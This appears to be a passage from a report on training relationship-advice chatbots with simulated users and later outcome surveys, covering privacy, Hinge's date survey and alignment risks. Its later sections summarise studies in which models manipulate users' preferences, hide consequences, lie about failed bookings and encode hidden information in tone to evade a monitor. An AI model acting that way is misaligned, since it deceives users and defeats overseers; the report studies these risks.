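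Researchers have also built *digital twins*, language models that answer questions as a specific person would. They often divide a twin's accuracy by how consistently the person repeats their own answers two weeks later, so a score of 1.0 means the twin does as well as the person. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that in earlier work, twins based on interviews and surveys scored 0.86 on a general social survey. Twins given only people's demographic details scored 0.74. In economic games, where people make choices about money, the score was 0.66.

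These twins had the person's own answers, but a simulated partner would have only the user's complaints, so the simulator would probably portray a typical partner. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that models often stay close to population averages even when they have text written by the individual, and that a low average error can hide this.

Predicting what someone will say is also easier than predicting how advice will change what they do. A simulator could forecast that contemptuous couples separate and still be wrong about whether getting answer A rather than B makes any difference to them. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that one set of twins matched people's answers about 88% as well as people matched their own, but reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects tested. The more useful check of hindsight simulation would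 be to simulate both groups of a finished trial, such as the one comparing an agreeable chatbot with a neutral one, and see whether the simulated difference matches the real one.

### Practising on simulated people

Even if a simulator can't forecast a couple's future, a chatbot might learn better habits by talking to simulated users over many turns. Whether those habits carry over to real people depends on how the developer builds the simulator. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained one assistant with a language model told to play a user, and another with a model trained on real users' messages. In tests with 283 people, the first assistant beat the untrained version 51% of the time, no detectable gain, while the second beat it 58% of the time.

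On a separate benchmark, the gap between the two assistants was widest in open-ended tasks such as creative writing, with no significant gap in maths or coding. Relationship advice is also very open-ended. Using a larger model to play the user didn't help. Because participants chose the assistant they preferred at the time, the study shows how well a chatbot's ability to please simulated users carries over to real ones, but it doesn't show whether the chatbot's advice works.

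Simulated users tend to be too easy to deal with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that customer-service chatbots succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people and up to 77.8% with simulated ones, who volunteered information and never became truly frustrated. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026), real users objected more than the main simulator did when an assistant challenged their position. That simulator mostly repeated its request, though three others behaved more like real users. An unusually patient simulated user would make answer B look easier to accept than it is, and a simulated partner with the same patience would make almost any apology look successful.

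The strongest evidence that practice on simulated people can help comes from psychiatry. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) trained a small Google model to interview simulated patients. Then 32 psychiatrists played patients in 60 scenarios, talking to both the trained and the untrained model without knowing which was which. Other psychiatrists read the transcripts and rated the trained model higher in 77% of the scenarios.

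The researchers also used the same AI grader to score conversations with simulated patients and with the psychiatrists who played patients. Training raised the score by 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1 with simulated patients, and by 0.21 with the psychiatrists, so the simulation showed the right direction of change but overestimated its size. It also poorly predicted which scenarios benefited most, as the gains in the two settings had a correlation of only 0.14. A developer could perhaps rely on a similar simulator to choose between two general styles of advice, but not to decide whether a particular user should leave a relationship.

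This training also had an advantage that relationship advice lacks, because each simulated patient had a written case history that a grader could use to check whether the model had uncovered the important facts. But the psychiatrists were acting, and nobody measured whether a real patient got better. In 256 simulated cases designed to be difficult, the trained model failed to recommend urgent care for 13% of patients, often when they had hidden a crisis behind ordinary complaints. A model giving relationship advice faces the same problem when a user doesn't mention that their partner is violent.

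Some methods use simulated users without hindsight. *RLVER* (2025) rewards a chatbot when the simulated user's emotions improve during the conversation, and *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes a chatbot trained on ratings that the simulated user gives after each answer. Both signals measure the simulated user's immediate satisfaction, as do the rewards for calming the user in *EIBench*.

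A developer who wants to try hindsight simulation on relationship advice could limit the harm from inventing the wrong partner by simulating many partners instead of one. For the quarrel over the weekends, the simulator could write a hundred partners who all fit the user's first message, including some who are overworked, some who have lost interest and a few who are violent, and try A and B with each. This would at least expose answers that fail badly when the partner is dangerous. But the average result still depends on how many partners of each kind the simulator writes. In the earlier example, with only the first two kinds of partner, A does better than B on average once 64 of the hundred have lost interest. The right number has to come from studies of real couples in which both partners give their own account, because more simulation can't supply it.

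## Whether outcome data could be used in training

Developers could learn about real couples by surveying their own users. The user who quarrelled over the weekends in November could agree to answer a few questions in May, and the developer could use the answers to train or test its chatbot. Searches turn up no developer that has trained a chatbot on later outcomes of relationship advice.

### From an answer to a label

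The process would have six steps, and each can fail.

1. The user consents to a later survey and to the use of the conversation. People who are embarrassed, or afraid that their partner will find out, may refuse.
2. The developer records which model version wrote each answer, with what instructions and what stored information about the user. If the app switches between models, one conversation may contain answers from several.
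3. Six months later, the developer sends the survey. Some users have left the service by then, and others don't want to think about the relationship.
4. The developer links the reply to the November conversation. It may no longer have the conversation, or the user may be describing a new partner.
5. The developer turns the reply into a label, the number that training will use. It has to decide how to score a separation and whether the partner's welfare counts.
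6. A training objective determines how the label changes the model. It has to divide the credit among many messages, and it may reward the chatbot for changing what the user reports instead of how the user is doing.

The fourth step conflicts with ordinary privacy practice. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company removes a deleted conversation from its back-end storage within 30 days. It keeps other chats for five years if the user allows training on them and for 30 days otherwise. A six-month outcome could therefore be linked only to the chats of users who had allowed training and had not deleted them. Someone whose partner checks their phone has a good reason to delete a chat about leaving, so the missing conversations would probably include some of the most important ones.

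Sharma and colleagues faced similar limits. Privacy restrictions confined them to single transcripts, so they couldn't follow a user across conversations. To study changes over a year, they had to use conversations that users had rated, because the company keeps those longer.

A developer could avoid part of the problem by storing only the date, the model version and the user's consent. That is enough to compare two versions by their users' replies in May, but training a reward model also requires the text of the answers.

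### How many labels a service could collect

Anthropic's sample gives a starting point for the supply. The consent and reply rates in the table are assumptions.

| Stage | Share that remains | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations, each from a different user | | 10,000,000 |
| Ask for relationship guidance | 0.7% | 70,000 |
| User consents | 10% | 7,000 |
| User replies months later | 50% | 3,500 |

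The first share could be higher. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which 1.9% of ChatGPT messages were about relationships or personal reflection. If the same share held for conversations, there would be 9,500 labels. The other two shares could easily be lower. With the first share unchanged, 2% consenting and 20% replying, there would be only 280 labels, and the developer would need 125 million conversations to get 3,500 labels.

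A large service has that many conversations. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. If each user had only one conversation a week, the service would reach ten million conversations in less than two hours and 125 million in less than a day.

Outcome labels would be plentiful but noisy. Suppose half the users got one version of the chatbot and half got another, and the better version improved well-being by 0.1 standard deviations. The version would then explain about 0.25% of the variation in users' scores, and the rest would come from everything else in their lives. Telling which version is better would take about 3,140 follow-up replies, so ten million conversations would yield roughly enough for one such comparison. If judges prefer one kind of answer 73% of the time, about 35 of their choices are enough to detect that preference. On these figures, one judge's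 choice provides about as much information as 90 outcome labels.

More conversations reduce noise but not the error from selective reply. In the earlier example, selective reply created a false six-point difference between the separation rates of two equally good versions. The typical chance error in that difference is about 1.3 points with 3,500 replies and about 0.13 points with 350,000, so the larger survey would only make the developer more confident in the wrong answer. For a large service, noise and selective reply are therefore more serious limits than volume.

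### What AI developers have done

In its April 2026 study of personal guidance, Anthropic wrote that following up with people through Anthropic Interviewer would be "a promising approach" to learning about real-world outcomes. Anthropic Interviewer is a survey tool in which Claude's users answer questions for the company's research.

The tool already does some of what a follow-up would need. Under the rules for sessions since March 23, 2026, Anthropic may analyse one person's answers to several studies together to see how their views change. It may also combine answers with aggregated summaries of how people use Claude. The combined data could show that people who often ask about relationships have become less happy, but not what Claude told a particular person. Anthropic may use study responses for "research and improvements", which leaves open whether they could become training labels.

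Sharma and colleagues, a team that includes Anthropic researchers, recommend research on preference learning that uses long-term outcomes instead of immediate satisfaction, and on chatbots that check in with users periodically. These are suggestions for future work, not a company plan.

Other developers have followed up with people for research. OpenAI studied emotional use of ChatGPT with the MIT Media Lab and found that the effects depended on how people used it and on their personal circumstances. One study followed close to 1,000 people for four weeks, and another surveyed 4,000 users, according to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI says ChatGPT might be making its most frequent users more lonely*. In Google DeepMind's *Tailored to you*, participants answered questions after each day's relationship advice. The companies can clearly recruit people and measure them repeatedly, but they have not shown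 that they can do it for six months or that training on the results would improve the advice.

### How Hinge asks about dates

Since October 2018, the dating app Hinge has used a feature called We Met to ask both users in a match about their date after they exchange phone numbers. Its chief executive, Justin McLeod, told VentureBeat that dating apps could previously track people only as far as a match and had "no idea how these dates went."

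Hinge's We Met survey asks users at most two questions: whether they met, and whether the date was the type of person they would see again. Elite Daily's *Hinge's Newest Feature Is Designed To Make Your Next First Date* reported at the launch that the survey arrives after four days because Hinge found that people who exchange numbers meet an average of four days later. Hinge's *What is We Met* says that a "no" to the second question affects whom the app recommends next, and that the other person never sees the answer. Users can also report a disrespectful date in the survey.

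Hinge tested longer surveys first but dropped the extra questions because the answers hardly varied, with chemistry and conversation nearly always deciding how a date went. Hinge planned to check answers to the short survey against other signs of success, such as people deleting the app, and against longer email surveys, according to Global Dating Insights' *‘We Met’ Gives Hinge Feedback on Users’ First Dates*. Hinge still advertises the follow-up in its app listing, so the practice has lasted for years in a commercial product.

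Engadget (2018) reported that in early tests, 90% of members said their first dates were great and 72% wanted a second. These figures depend on who answered. If 70% of all dates were great, and people who had a great date were four times as likely to reply as those who didn't, the survey would also show about 90%. The figures also describe the dates, so they can't show whether the feedback improved later recommendations.

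A chatbot developer could copy Hinge's short survey, its private answers and its practice of timing the survey for when something is likely to have happened. The rest is harder to copy, because Hinge asks after only four days about a person it recommended, and both people on the date have accounts and can answer for themselves. A survey about relationship advice would come after six months and cover months of shared life, and usually only one partner has spoken to the chatbot.

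### Keeping intimate data for months

A chat about a relationship may describe affairs, illnesses, sex or violence. To link it to an outcome months later, the developer has to keep the chat, or a summary of it, along with a way to contact the user. During those months, a hacker, a court or an employee might get access to it. The survey is also a risk, because a notification reading "Are you still thinking of leaving?" could appear on a locked phone in front of the partner. The question should appear only after the user has opened the app and chosen to see it.

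In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets the main limits. A company may collect personal data only for specified purposes and may not keep it in identifiable form longer than those purposes require. Data about health, sex life and sexual orientation has extra protection, and the most obvious basis for using it is the person's explicit consent. If a user withdraws that consent, the developer can delete the conversation, but removing its influence from a model already trained on it would be much harder.

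The law protects the partner too. A user can consent only for themselves, so the developer needs another legal basis for storing what the user wrote about the partner's depression or infidelity. The GDPR also generally requires a company to inform people when it obtains their data from someone else, but informing the partner would reveal the user's private conversation. The GDPR makes exceptions, including for some research, but a developer can't assume that they cover the training of a commercial product.

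Removing names gives a couple only limited privacy, because an account of three cancelled weekends and a stay with a friend could still identify them to anyone who knows them. Recruiting volunteers for a separate study avoids some of these problems. Participants in Luettgau and colleagues' British trial knew from the start that they were in a study, so nobody had to ask them later for permission to use old private chats. The partner's privacy remains a problem unless both partners join.

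### How later outcomes can reward influence

Safety researchers' more basic objection is that a chatbot can raise a later score by changing what the user wants or how the user judges the result, as well as by helping the user. This objection would apply even if every user consented and replied.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Its developer has trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction. The assistant soothes her worries about health because this makes her more satisfied than urging her to eat well would. Alice ends up truly satisfied with an outcome that would have horrified her at the start.

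Their model gives a person a state of mind, θ, that includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions and can change at each step. How good an event is depends on which θ judges it. If the person looks back from the end, at step H, the total is

final reward = R(step 1; θ_H) + R(step 2; θ_H) + … + R(step H; θ_H)

Asking people in May whether the advice they got in November was good comes close to this. Carroll and colleagues warn that this approach gives the system "carte blanche" to influence people, because it no longer counts the judgement they had when they asked for help.

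Suppose the user in the quarrel rates the relationship at 50 out of 100 in November. One chatbot helps the couple agree on a rule for cancelling plans, and the user rates the relationship at 60 in May. Another persuades the user that nobody can expect a partner to keep plans. Nothing changes at home, but the user rates the relationship at 70 in May. Training on the May rating would favour the second chatbot.

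But couples sometimes need lower expectations. The integrative therapy in Christensen's trial teaches partners to accept what is unlikely to change, and few people would call that manipulation. The May rating can't distinguish healthy acceptance from resignation. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their formal model, in which two mathematically identical stories can seem sinister or benign depending on what the influence is.

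Asking every month wouldn't solve the problem. In another of the paper's examples, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob's first reaction counts as −100, but once he has changed, each further step counts as +100. The total is positive from the third step, so a system that plans far enough ahead will always influence him. Retraining on newer preferences doesn't help either, because by then Bob says he wants more of the same.

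Williams and colleagues produced a small version of this in simulation. A simulated user asked a chatbot whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, then decided, and later rated the conversation. Users who went ahead were given a pleasant experience, which could raise their ratings. During training, the chatbot began to leave out the harmful consequences, and far more simulated users went ahead.

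The researchers call this set-up unrealistic, and each conversation had only two steps. When they tried up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much further. The experiment shows that training can reinforce steering a user's decisions to improve a later rating, but it does not show that current methods could do this over six months.

Noise in outcome data offers less protection against strategies with large effects, because a chatbot can learn them more easily from labels that mostly reflect other things. Suppose better advice raises the May score by 0.02 standard deviations, while persuading users to see their relationship more favourably raises it by 0.2. The number of labels needed to detect an effect falls with the square of its size, so the effect of persuasion could be detected with one hundredth of the data, and the chatbot would probably learn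 to persuade users long before it learned to give better advice.

### Approval instead of outcomes

One proposed remedy is to stop training on distant results. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes ordinary *reward hacking*, in which a single bad action such as a flattering answer gets a high reward, from a multi-step kind in which several actions work together. For example, a chatbot could lower a user's expectations throughout January and get a high rating in June as a result.

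Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the rewards that follow it, usually giving later ones less weight. MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) credits it only with

reward now + approval

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be, made without seeing what happens. For relationship advice, an experienced counsellor might judge whether suggesting a talk is likely to help this couple. A good rating from the user in June would not change the approval, so a message that prepares the user to give one would be reinforced only if the counsellor thought it was good advice.

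Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on a model that reviewed invented loan applications. The model had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. With ordinary training, but not with MONA, the model learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.

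When the researchers based the approval on results, the trained model again learned to hide nationality in its tone. They had a fixed copy of the model finish each task and used the outcome as the approval. This is the experiment closest to training on outcome surveys. If a developer scores every message from January by what the user reported in June, it is again training on the distant reward, even if it calls the score approval.

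For the same reason, they prefer foresight feedback to hindsight feedback for future superhuman systems. They cite the shopping experiments with hindsight simulation as an example of hindsight feedback. They rank an overseer's own predictions as the safest way to produce approval, followed by predictions from a research team or a prediction market. They consider simulated outcomes riskier and say that using real outcomes removes the safety benefit entirely.

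There are good replies to this argument. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA doesn't prevent sycophancy, because a flattering answer takes only one step. MONA also depends on the overseer's judgement. If counsellors are wrong about which advice helps, the chatbot will learn their mistake, with no outcome data to correct it. The researchers don't recommend the method for today's systems, which they consider limited enough that developers can detect and correct most reward hacking.

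A short horizon doesn't remove the incentive to influence people either. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system chooses clickbait when it looks one step ahead, but has a reason not to when it looks further. They compare eight possible objectives and find that each either rewards some undesirable influence or is so cautious that it may rule out useful help. Relationship advice can't avoid influencing people, since they ask for it in order to think or act differently.

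One of the eight objectives suggests a useful check, which is to accept a system only if every version of the person, before and after any change, would prefer having it to not having it. A developer could approximate this by recording what the user wants in November, then judging the result in May by both the old goal and the new one. Advice that succeeds by both is less likely to have worked by changing what the user wants. The check would be too strict for many break-ups, where the user wanted to save the relationship in November but is glad by May that it ended.

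### Four ways to use the same data

How strongly the objection applies to each use depends on how directly an outcome changes the model and whether a person has to understand the result first. The reply counts in the table are based on an assumed effect of 0.1 standard deviations.

| Use | What it needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Direct reward | Full conversations and a steady supply of new outcomes | Training reinforces anything that raises the later score |
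| Reward model trained on outcomes | Many thousands of full conversations with randomly varied answers | The same, and it can score answers unlike any in the data |
| Checking AI graders and written principles | About 3,140 replies for each principle tested | People misread a chance result and write a bad rule |
| Release tests | About 3,140 replies for each pair of versions | The developer chooses versions that influence replies |

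Using outcome data directly as a reward is the worst choice. It needs the most data, the outcomes arrive after the developer has replaced the model, and training can reinforce a strategy without anyone knowing why it works.

A reward model trained on past outcomes could score answers in new conversations. Varying the answers at random would keep the model from crediting advice for outcomes that were due to a patient partner. It wouldn't fix the problem of influence, because the model would still give a high score to any answer that tends to produce a happy reply. The prediction market in Farquhar and colleagues' ranking has a similar flaw, since traders could notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward without ever mentioning the trick.

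Filtering the training data with another AI model would catch only some of this. When Williams and colleagues filtered harmful examples out of a travel-booking task, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of booking at all, which was harder to detect.

Checking a grader is safer because people learn from the outcome before anyone changes the chatbot. Suppose a written principle tells the chatbot to ask about the partner's view before giving a verdict. The developer could randomly assign volunteers to versions with and without that principle and compare their outcomes in May. If the principle makes no difference or does harm, the developer can read conversations that volunteers agreed to share, work out why, and revise the principle. Testing ten principles this way would take about 31,400 replies, which would require some 90 million conversations. A developer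 could manage that for the few principles that matter most, such as when to recommend leaving.

Release tests are the cheapest and easiest to start. The developer compares a new version with the old one to decide whether to keep the new one, and doesn't need the text of anyone's conversation. Choosing between versions still selects for high scores, but six releases a year allow only six choices, while training makes an enormous number of small adjustments. That leaves much less room for a hidden strategy to develop. The risk grows if the developer tests dozens of candidates and keeps whichever scores highest.

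Comparing two versions of a chatbot also can't show whether either is better than no chatbot. Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for 14 days or one day. Those who stopped for longer became less lonely than the others and spent more time with people, and the difference in loneliness was still present two weeks after they resumed using AI. Most had used AI mainly for productivity, so the result is weak evidence about relationship advice. But it means a new version could beat the old one in every release test while both leave users lonelier than they would otherwise be. Some tests should therefore include a group that agrees not to use a chatbot.
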